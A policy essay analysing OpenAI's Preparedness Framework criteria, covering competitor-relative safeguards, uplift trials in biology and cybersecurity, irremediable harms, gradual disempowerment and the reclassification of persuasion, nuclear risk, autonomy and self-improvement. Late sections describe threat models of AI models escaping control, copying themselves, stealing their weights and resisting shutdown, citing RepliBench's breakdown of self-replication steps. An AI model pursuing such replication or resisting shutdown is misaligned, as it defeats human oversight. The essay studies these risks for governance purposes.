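Because OpenAI's criterion leaves frontier AI out of the comparison, biological risks still count as net new no matter how many companies release models that can help people make weapons. But if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in a tracked area without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its own requirements in that area, including by weakening safeguards.

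OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done. It must also conclude that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. Finally, it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

The clause has a reasonable basis. If anyone can download an equally capable model that answers every question about dangerous viruses, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same questions, and its refusals still hinder legitimate researchers. OpenAI also argues that another developer's reckless release would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

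Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, doubt that a company could establish all this reliably. It would have to know how capable the rival's model is, yet Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. It would also have to know what safeguards the rival uses, but companies often keep these confidential. If it overestimated the rival's capabilities or underestimated the safeguards, it could weaken its own protections without good reason.

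Even with perfect information, weaker safeguards might add to the risk. A terrorist might not know that the rival's model is dangerous, or might find it hard to run, and use OpenAI's better-known product instead. Someone might also get further by using both models than by using either one alone. Williams and colleagues think the argument is weakest for loss of control. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance of at least one escaping would be almost 2%, so the second company can't justify its risk by pointing to the first company's.

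Williams and colleagues also fear a race to the bottom in which the least responsible company sets the standard for the others. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the rival is a partial defense. Two companies that both followed it couldn't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to remain more protective than the other. But both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

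Mowshowitz is more sympathetic. He thinks the clause creates good incentives as long as everyone agrees on what counts as dangerous, and he particularly likes the public acknowledgement. He would also make OpenAI name the other company and explain what it did wrong. He suggests that a trusted third party confirm that OpenAI's model is no more capable than the rival's and that its safeguards include all of the rival's and more. Otherwise, he warns, each company could claim the other was the reckless one.

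Other companies make such comparisons too. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies' frameworks referred to competitors' models in assessing risk, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic had a similar clause, under which it would also make the case for regulation to the US government. Google DeepMind had dropped a statement that whether it adopted its protocols might depend on what others did. It still allowed weaker security for a model that was no more capable than public models with weaker security.

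Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other developers' models, when it decides whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient. The clause's conditions don't apply to this step, so a rival's release could influence an ordinary decision without any public announcement.

### A new risk, or more of an old one?

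OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be net new, but it defines High capabilities as those that significantly increase "existing risk vectors" for severe harm. Only the Critical level requires a qualitatively new threat, so the definition of High seems to conflict with the net new requirement.

The qualifiers resolve most of the conflict. In biology, the High threshold concerns known threats, but a novice who could not previously create them is a new kind of actor. In cybersecurity, OpenAI worries about a much greater volume of existing attacks, and an attacker who can use them against thousands of targets at once is operating at a new scale.

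The qualifiers don't cover every case. Suppose a team of trained biologists has a 10% chance of making a certain weapon today, and a model raises that to 30% without changing the team, the budget or the size of the attack. The outcome was already possible, so on a strict reading it isn't net new. But OpenAI's stated concern at the High level in biology is a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks, and this model triples the likelihood.

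OpenAI can defend its wording, since scale, actor and cost are only examples and it could add likelihood to the description. The problem also has little effect on biology, which already qualifies because of the risk from novices. It would matter more for a new area in which AI only helped people succeed more often at something they could already do, because a strict assessor would leave that area off the list however large the increase.

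The Frontier Model Forum avoids the problem by asking whether a model creates "heightened" risk rather than just offering a similarly effective alternative to existing tools such as search engines. This test still excludes a model that only repeats what an attacker could easily find online, much as California's law excludes some publicly available information. The Forum's wording also fits OpenAI's High threshold better than OpenAI's own criterion does.

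### What biology trials have found

The most direct way to measure what a model adds is to give it to one group of people, give another group only the baseline tools, and compare the results. Researchers call the difference uplift.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without human guidance, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

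The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only 4 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that chance could easily explain. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the other group, though this narrowly missed statistical significance.

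The researchers later combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. If 10 in 100 novices could complete a task with the internet alone, about 14 could complete it with a model. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times as likely, or from about 7 novices in 100 to 26.

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They had also expected cell culture to be harder for novices than it was. A developer that guesses what people can do without its model risks making similar mistakes.

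The trial also reveals a problem with the wording of the net-new criterion. OpenAI and Meta ask whether an outcome is impossible without AI, but five people in the internet group completed the core tasks. A strict assessor could conclude that a model that raised novices' success rate tenfold would add nothing new, since some novices could already do the work. The result doesn't mean that novices can already make biological weapons, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. But it does suggest that developers should compare success rates instead of asking whether something is possible.

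Tests on a computer have produced very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI outperformed experts without it. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

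The study was small, and its ten participants without a science background answered questions under both conditions. A few participants found some of the questions online. On one virology task, everyone received the paper the task was based on, which probably reduced the difference between the groups.

The gap between 4.16 and 1.4 probably arises partly because solving a problem on a screen requires no manual skill. But wrong advice also held people back in the laboratory. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a November reanalysis of the laboratory trial's transcripts, in which SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, for example about which pieces of DNA to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Novices might therefore get more help from current models than the trial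 suggests, though nobody can tell how much more from accuracy alone.

### Measuring novelty in cybersecurity

Evidence on what AI adds to people's abilities is weaker in cybersecurity. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) notes that most tests measure how well AI performs technical tasks, and that less is known about its effect on novices. The study compares an AI-assisted beginner's results with those of people who attempted a national hacking challenge, and reports signs that AI lowers the barrier to entry. But without a randomized control group, it can't separate the effect of the AI from the beginner's own ability and practice.

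A control group matters less when a model can carry out an attack by itself, because the developer can compare the model with human experts instead. Meta does this in its scenario for software vulnerabilities, which covers flaws that a team of experts would need at least a month, on average, to find. If a model finds such a flaw in a day for a few hundred dollars, the developer doesn't need a trial with novices to see that finding it so cheaply is new.

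Researchers can also estimate the baseline from past crimes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small company. It first estimates the risk if attackers make no significant use of AI, then the risk if all of them use it fully. The difference is the marginal risk of AI as a whole, which is useful for deciding what to track but doesn't show how much risk one new model adds. The method works less well for loss of control because there is no baseline without AI, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out.

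A baseline without AI will also become harder to test. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on the internet group's devices and network, and four people in that group still reported using them occasionally. Zhang and colleagues had to keep their control group away from the AI summaries in Google's search results. Future participants may have learned much of what they know from AI before a trial begins, which would make the control group look more capable and the model's contribution look smaller. Developers that want to keep comparing models with the tools of 2021 may have to rely increasingly on older trials.

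## Why must the harm be immediate or beyond repair?

A risk can be plausible, measurable, severe and new and still fail OpenAI's last criterion, which is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". This excludes harms that people would have time to notice and put right. A harm needs only one of the two properties to meet the criterion.

### What the "or" lets in

| | People can repair it | Nobody can repair it |
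|---|---|---|
| Sudden harm | Passes: a cyberattack cuts off a country's electricity until engineers restore it | Passes: an explosion kills thousands of people |
| Slow harm | Fails: online fraud rises over several years until banks learn to block it | Passes: a virus with no treatment spreads for months |

Requiring both properties would exclude the power cut and the slow virus too. The Frontier Model Forum uses both "and" and "or" in the same report. It introduces safety frameworks as policies for risks that are "severe and irreversible", but its list of features refers to harms that are instantaneous or potentially irreversible.

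OpenAI writes that the severe harms must be "inevitable", which suggests that a harm is "irremediable" only if nobody could step in before the total became severe. If the word meant only that victims can't recover, every lethal risk would meet the criterion, and it would exclude only financial harms. On the narrower reading, the hypothetical chatbot that causes 1,000 deaths a year among a billion users doesn't meet the criterion. Each death is permanent, but the company could change the product after the first few hundred, so the later deaths that would make the total severe are neither immediate nor inevitable.

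It's also unclear when an outcome counts as "realized", the point from which OpenAI judges whether the harm is immediate or beyond repair. If the outcome is the release of a virus, people feel nothing for days, so the harm meets the criterion only if no quarantine or vaccine could contain it. If the outcome is thousands of deaths, the harm is immediate by definition, as is any other severe harm judged this way. The criterion can therefore exclude a severe harm only if the outcome is an early event, such as the release. OpenAI seems to think of biology this way, since it warns that a new and highly dangerous agent could kill millions of people "with few available societal safeguards".

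### When it is cheaper to wait

The criterion exists because responding to a harm after it begins can cost less than preventing it. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million, and without it there is a 20% chance of harm. If the harm could be repaired for $30 million, waiting would cost $6 million on average (0.2 × $30 million), so waiting would be better. If the harm could not be repaired and the loss was $100 million, waiting would cost $20 million on average, so taking the precaution would be better. The two choices cost the same on average when the loss is $50 million.

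The case for waiting assumes that somebody notices the harm in time. Suppose a precaution costs 10, and without it there is a 20% chance of harm. Repair costs 30 if people catch the problem early, but they lose 100 if they don't. With an even chance of catching it early, the harm would cost 65 on average, so the expected cost of waiting would be 13, which is more than the precaution. Waiting is cheaper only if the chance of catching the problem early is above about 71%.

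Permanence matters even more when a decision maker expects to learn something useful soon. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, reached this conclusion independently. A builder can postpone developing a wild valley but can't undo the development. Someone who compares only the average costs and benefits of building today will build too often, because that comparison leaves out the value of being able to act on new information.

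The same reasoning applies to releasing a model. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous, and will learn in a year whether it is. Releasing the model brings benefits of 4 in the first year and 16 after that. If the model is dangerous and people still have it after the first year, it causes harm of 80.

- If the developer publishes the model's weights, it can't take them back. Releasing now is worth 4 on average (20 − 0.2 × 80).
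- If the developer waits a year and then releases the model only if it's safe, the average is 12.8 (0.8 × 16).
- If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can release now and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. The average is then 16.8 (4 + 0.8 × 16).

If the odds and the possible harm are the same, a developer should wait when it can't reverse the release and go ahead when it can. By the same argument, precautions that the developer can lift later, such as a delay, are better than ones it can't.

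These arguments support the "irremediable" half of the criterion better than the "instantaneous" half. A sudden harm that people could repair cheaply would meet the criterion, even though waiting would cost less. OpenAI's severity criterion mostly solves this problem, because a harm that people can repair cheaply isn't severe unless it also kills or gravely injures thousands, and a sudden harm that is severe does enormous damage before anyone can react.

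Whether a harm is too sudden depends on how fast people can respond. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying activity by a model in training or testing. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff would have time to do this if a model needed a day to do serious damage, but not if it needed only ten minutes.

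### Slow harms that nobody reverses

American companies began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s, despite warnings from some doctors. The last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars stopped in 2021. Refiners could have left the lead out at any time, but people disputed the harm for decades while the lead permanently damaged children's brains. A harm that is easy to stop in principle can therefore still do a great deal of permanent damage before anyone stops it.

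The main objection to OpenAI's criterion is that some harms from AI could follow this pattern and pass the point of repair before people agreed they were harms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden takeover or any AI system that seeks power. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaced people in these roles, the institutions would have less reason to serve them. For example, a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less need to keep workers satisfied.

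Each step could look sensible at the time, because a company or country that refused to use AI might fall behind its competitors. The changes could also reinforce each other, for example if companies used their growing wealth to influence laws. By the time most people objected, they might no longer have the economic or political power to change course.

Read literally, OpenAI's criterion doesn't exclude this scenario, because a slow harm meets it if nobody can repair the damage. But this is hard to prove in advance. In the early stages, voters and governments could still reverse the process, so an assessor would probably conclude that feasible remedies exist. The harm becomes clearly irremediable only when it's too late for the classification to help.

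A harm fails Meta's criterion only if it is both gradual and remediable. Meta is looser when it concedes that harms can fall outside its framework if they are gradual or partly repairable. It may have meant only to give examples of what can count against including a harm. But if Meta excludes harms just for being gradual, it excludes gradual disempowerment even if the result would be permanent.

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk leads to an abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption. Together these harms weaken a society until a shock that it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. An assessor who judged the harms one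 at a time could reject each as repairable, and so might track the final shock but would miss the weakening that made it so destructive.

A simple model shows why this kind of damage is hard to foresee. Suppose a society can repair 10 units of damage a year, and AI causes 1 unit in the first year, 2 in the second, and so on. People repair everything for the first ten years, so an assessor who looked for lasting damage in year 10 would find none. After year 11 there is 1 unit of unrepaired damage, after year 12 there are 3, and after year 15 there are 15. If unrepaired damage also makes further repairs harder, the total grows even faster.

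Mowshowitz agrees that a developer can leave out a harm if people can deal with it after it starts and "muddle through", but he objects that people may be able to reverse a harm and not want to. He was writing about persuasion, where the victims might be persuaded that nothing is wrong. The point also applies to gradual disempowerment, because people who have come to rely on AI systems for income or advice might oppose attempts to limit those systems.

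Developers can reasonably reply that a safety framework is the wrong tool for harms of this kind. A framework sets rules for one model at a time, but gradual disempowerment depends much more on how many institutions adopt AI and what they use it for. A test of one model can't measure that, and if one company held its model back, its customers could switch to a competitor's. Slow harms also give governments time to pass laws that apply to everyone. Even without the irremediability criterion, gradual disempowerment would probably fail the measurability criterion, because no capability evaluation closely tracks it.

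This is a strong argument against making gradual disempowerment a Tracked Category, but it doesn't justify leaving the danger out altogether. None of OpenAI's Research Categories covers it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much of the economy's income goes to AI systems and how much to human workers. AI developers know more than almost anyone about which jobs their customers give to models, so they could help collect that evidence.

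Developers could also make the criterion more useful by comparing how long a harm takes to become severe or permanent with how long people would need to notice it, agree that it's a harm, and act. A harm that takes twenty years to become permanent would qualify if society needed thirty years to respond. Both estimates would be rough, but comparing them would draw attention to society's response, which the current wording covers only with the word "feasible".

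### Can people repair a cyberattack?

OpenAI and Meta both track cybersecurity, although it seems to fit this criterion poorly because software companies can usually remove a flaw with an update, called a patch. One reason is that a patch can't undo harm that an attack has already done. If an attack shuts down hospitals, patients may die before the computers are working again, and no update can recover stolen secrets. OpenAI fears that a model at the Critical threshold could let a single attacker hack military or industrial systems. Harm from such an attack could be immediate, which is enough for cybersecurity as a whole to meet this criterion.

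One of Meta's cyber outcomes is harder to justify. It covers large-scale fraud, including "pig butchering", in which a scammer spends weeks or months winning a victim's trust before stealing their savings. AI could let scammers run far more of these schemes at once. But the losses would build up victim by victim, banks and police could respond as they grew, and some victims might get their money back. That sounds much like the gradual, partly repairable harm that Meta says its framework excludes.

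The harm from attacks that exploit software flaws depends largely on whether defenders install a patch before attackers strike. The many flaws that AI models found in 2026 provide some evidence on this. Anthropic has used its Claude models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers had released patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Anthropic warns that releasing a patch doesn't guarantee that many users have installed it.

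The security company VulnCheck reported a lower number in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), with only 217 flaws marked as fixed, 15 more than in early September. (Glasswing is the Anthropic project behind much of this work.) Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that both numbers come from Anthropic. The 217 are the flaws marked "fixed" in its public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. He also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ended its article by advertising its products.

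Even 12% probably makes the repair effort look worse than it is. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between September 8 and November 2, so maintainers had probably received many of the reports less than two months earlier. Some reports also describe bugs that aren't dangerous. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service didn't describe security flaws. They rated six others as low severity and had not yet assessed the remaining nine.

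Still, AI is finding possible flaws much faster than people can check them. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By November 2, the total had reached 37,966, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. This backlog resembles the simple model of a society that can repair only so much damage each year, except that an unchecked flaw does no harm until an attacker finds it.

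Attackers are increasingly likely to find an undisclosed flaw, because if one model can discover it, another can too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that, from January 1, 2027, the company will give maintainers 30 days before it publishes a serious flaw and 45 days before it publishes any other, down from 90. Anthropic explained that the old deadline assumed a flaw would stay private for months, but that the company now sees more cases in which someone else finds the same flaw. VulnCheck, though critical of the project, drew a similar conclusion because the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November.

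Thirty days is still slow compared with the attackers. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of a flaw becoming public (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). For high-severity flaws, the average was within three days (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*).

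Attackers moved even faster against OpenEMR, a free program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use to keep patients' records. In November 2026, VulnCheck set up decoy servers running vulnerable versions of the program in seven countries. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began exploiting five newly catalogued flaws within 24 hours. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks. Attackers stole database passwords and installed hidden ways back in, which a later patch might not remove. The experiment doesn't show how many real clinics they broke into, because VulnCheck left its servers vulnerable on purpose.

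Many organizations don't finish repairs even when they know that attackers are using a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Verizon found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws detected in their systems, and that repairs were taking longer than before (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*).

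The evidence on actual attacks is more reassuring. VulnCheck identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had found, and attackers had exploited only two. In July, Poireault (2026) reported a similar rate for AI-discovered flaws in general in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. Rapid7 found signs of AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter. These figures cover only detected attacks, but they suggest that finding a flaw and patching it later usually works.

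But OpenAI's criterion concerns the worst attacks, and a low average is weak evidence about those. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw in the right system. If attackers strike within days and repairs take weeks, the most dangerous flaws are irremediable in practice, even though a programmer could eventually fix each one. On this evidence, OpenAI and Meta are right to keep cybersecurity on their lists.

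That could change, since models also help programmers write patches. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. If patching became fast enough, more cyber harms would be repairable, and the case for tracking them would be weaker. But patching may speed up last for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, where a sudden attack could do some of the worst damage. Anthropic expects that vendors won't always be able to meet its new deadlines for such software.

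## How did OpenAI apply the criteria to persuasion, nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-improvement?

When OpenAI introduced its five criteria in April 2025, it also changed its list of capabilities. It removed persuasion, moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a Research Category, and split model autonomy into parts, of which only AI self-improvement is a Tracked Category. OpenAI explained these changes in three short paragraphs and did not go through all five criteria for any of the capabilities, so readers mostly have to infer which criterion led to each decision.

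### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion on the 2023 scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. Under the 2023 rules, reaching the next level could have delayed a product, though that would have been a big step. The timing of OpenAI's update still worried Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes her as saying it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems approached them.

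OpenAI offered two reasons. First, it believes many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. For example, it helps run C2PA, a group that develops technical standards for recording where images and other media came from, and it has supported bills on the subject in Florida and California. Second, it said persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It didn't name a criterion, but the same sentence refers to its definition of severe harm, so it probably meant severity. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, similarly told Axios that the framework exists to focus on catastrophic risks and is not "the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

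OpenAI removed persuasion from the list either because it had come to see persuasion as less dangerous or because it had started to apply its definition of severe harm more strictly. The definition alone can't explain the removal, because OpenAI used much the same one in 2023, when it put persuasion on the list.

Mowshowitz thinks the decision rests on a different criterion, since the only technical ground he could find for it was that harm from persuasion is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. He objects that people who have been persuaded may not want to undo the harm. A sufficiently persuasive model could convince its users, and perhaps other AI systems, that it isn't dangerously persuasive. The 2023 description of a model rated critical, he notes, was that it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest". He doesn't see how society could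 defend itself against that, even with advance warning.

A hypothetical case shows how persuasion could meet both disputed criteria. Suppose a chatbot persuades millions of people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic, and 5,000 of them die. Those deaths would count as severe harm. The harm would seem remediable if health officials could correct the false belief, but their correction would fail if people trusted the chatbot more than the officials. Novelty is harder to establish, because people have spread false claims about vaccines for as long as vaccines have existed. An assessor would have to show that the model made such a campaign much larger or cheaper.

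Several critics made broader complaints to Goldman and Kahn. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, thought OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more cautious and described AI's power to persuade in politics as "still a contested issue".

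The decision also had defenders. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, told the reporters that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion. He thought the risk was hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mostly critical commentary on the new version, also supports removing persuasion, though its author remains somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive.

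These arguments are a better case for taking persuasion off the tracked list than for dropping it from the framework. If persuasion is hard to test and its worst effects are still hypothetical, it would have fitted well among the new Research Categories. OpenAI promised to keep studying persuasion but didn't explain why it left persuasion out of those categories.

### How persuasive are the models?

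Goldman and Kahn note that persuasive ability isn't dangerous in itself, and mention an experiment by researchers at Cornell and MIT. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had about 2,200 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. The chatbot moved people toward the truth, but the result also shows that a short conversation can lastingly change beliefs that many psychologists had considered very hard to shift.

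Elections are closer to what OpenAI worried about in 2023. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate before national elections. In the United States, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points.

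How much this matters depends on how many people a chatbot reaches. Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks to 5% of voters and changes the votes of 4% of them. Then 0.2% of all voters switch sides (0.05 × 0.04), which changes the margin by 0.4 percentage points, enough to reverse only a very close result. If half of all voters used an equally persuasive assistant that favored one candidate, 2% would switch and the margin would change by 4 points, enough to decide many elections. OpenAI's terms of service and misuse monitoring are aimed at uses like the campaign's chatbot. They would do little about a bias in the assistant itself, which OpenAI addresses through separate work on bias and its rules for model behavior.

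The largest of these studies suggests that testing each new model might miss much of the danger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Making models larger or giving them personal information about the user had smaller effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

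This partly supports OpenAI's position. If persuasiveness depends mostly on how someone trains and instructs a model, watching for misuse after release may reveal more than testing beforehand. But a developer could include such training in its tests, as OpenAI already tries to do when it looks for the most help a determined attacker could get from a model. The results also weaken the claim that persuasion can't be measured, although a change of opinion in a survey is an imperfect guide to how people will act.

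None of these experiments found anything near the critical level that OpenAI set in 2023. But they all used models from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI stopped rating its models for persuasion in April 2025, so nobody can use its ratings to tell whether Astra is closer to that level than its predecessors were.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation for nuclear weapons. Basic information about their design is public, but building one that works requires extensive classified knowledge, specialized equipment and fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion). Because the law controls both the information and the equipment, OpenAI argues that nobody outside a classified setting can fully study how nuclear weapons are developed.

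This explanation draws on both plausibility and measurability. The need for fissile material makes the path to harm less plausible, because a model can't supply uranium. The risk is also harder to measure because weapon design requires classified information, so OpenAI can't easily tell whether a model's answer would help a weapon designer.

The point about materials is strong for terrorists but weaker for governments. A country that already had enriched uranium might mainly lack expertise, which a model could provide. OpenAI seems to have this possibility in mind, because its Research Category includes a model's ability to speed up nuclear development "while remaining undetected".

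Secrecy is a better reason to work with people who have security clearances than to put nuclear weapons in a lower category. Anthropic, for example, has had its models tested by the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. OpenAI also planned to consult American national security officials on how to assess the risk. In the meantime, it trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons and tests whether they refuse.

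The move caused little controversy. Mowshowitz, who objected to most of the other changes, considers biology by far the biggest of the four traditional weapons threats and thinks nuclear risk still gets enough attention.

OpenAI's treatment of radiological weapons is harder to follow. A "dirty bomb" uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, which an attacker could take from a hospital or a factory. It doesn't require fissile material or classified physics, so neither reason for moving nuclear weapons applies. OpenAI said only that nuclear risks are probably much more severe and that it would study them first.

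Severity would have been a better reason. In 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and people passed around the glowing powder from inside it. About 250 people were contaminated and four died. A deliberate attack could be worse but would probably not kill thousands. It might still make part of a city unusable for years, so OpenAI would have to estimate whether the economic damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It has not published such an estimate.

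### Autonomy and replication

In 2023, OpenAI grouped several dangers under model autonomy. It would rate a model critical if the model could survive and copy itself "in the wild" at a profit with little human instruction, steal its own weights despite current security, or do AI research entirely by itself. Any one of these would have stopped further development. The 2025 framework has no threshold for a model that can support and copy itself, though stealing its weights would probably count as a cyber capability.

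OpenAI divided autonomy, apart from self-improvement, into two Research Categories, Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation. Its definition of the second includes resisting shutdown and committing crimes that together cause severe harm. OpenAI said the threat models for both were "not yet sufficiently mature" for a Tracked Category. Maturity isn't one of the five criteria, though plausibility comes closest to it.

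OpenAI's definition of the category makes it harder to find a plausible path from replication to severe harm, because the harm must occur without the model using any capability that OpenAI already tracks. A model that broke into other companies' servers to run copies of itself would count under cybersecurity, so analysts have to imagine a model that spreads and causes severe harm without hacking anything.

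A model whose weights are already public could do that by renting servers, downloading itself and paying the bills with money from online scams. For a model that OpenAI keeps on its own computers, the first step is nearly always stealing the weights, which is a cyberattack. OpenAI's definition avoids counting the same danger twice, but the threat model looks immature partly because OpenAI has moved its clearest examples elsewhere.

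Mowshowitz rejected the claim of immaturity outright, arguing that autonomy was developing quickly. He cited RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published that month. RepliBench breaks replication into steps, such as getting money and servers, copying the weights and staying in operation. The best of the five models tested succeeded at least half the time on 15 of the 20 kinds of task when given ten attempts at each. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves but were improving fast.

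These results suggest that developers could already measure at least the parts of replication, but they don't show how a self-copying model would go on to cause severe harm. OpenAI was therefore applying its criteria fairly strictly, and Mowshowitz was objecting to the criteria themselves, which require someone to describe in advance how that harm would happen.

Long-range Autonomy does no harm without some other dangerous skill, but it can turn a tool that helps an attacker into a system that attacks by itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI never committed to measuring autonomy for each release or publishing the results, even though autonomy may determine whether OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned behavior. OpenAI could fix this serious gap by testing autonomy whenever it tests a Tracked Category, without having to show that autonomy causes severe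 harm alone.

### Self-improvement

Self-improvement is the only one of these capabilities that OpenAI explicitly matched to several criteria, calling it a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk". The danger is that AI could speed up AI research so much that new capabilities appear faster than people can test and control them. OpenAI also said that it used different tests for self-improvement than for autonomy, which implies that it considered the risk measurable.

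The problem with this explanation is that OpenAI described the consequences of self-improvement as "hard-to-predict", which makes this threat model look much like the ones it had just called immature. Self-improvement also does harm indirectly, by moving faster than OpenAI can oversee it, and OpenAI says Research Categories include capabilities that cause no direct harm but could weaken its safeguards. By the standard OpenAI applied to replication, self-improvement could easily have become a Research Category.

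There are still good reasons to treat self-improvement differently. Faster research would increase every other risk on the list and shorten the time available to prepare for each. OpenAI can also observe the effect inside the company before it releases a model, whereas it has little chance to watch a model survive by itself on the internet. In August 2026, OpenAI cited rapid progress in its internal research as one reason stronger safeguards had become more urgent.

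OpenAI already tracked AI research in 2023 as part of a broader category, so tracking self-improvement separately was a smaller change than it seems. Under the 2023 threshold, a model was rated critical if it could do AI research entirely by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to train models with half the computing power. The 2025 threshold requires either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or progress at five times the pace of 2024, sustained for several months.

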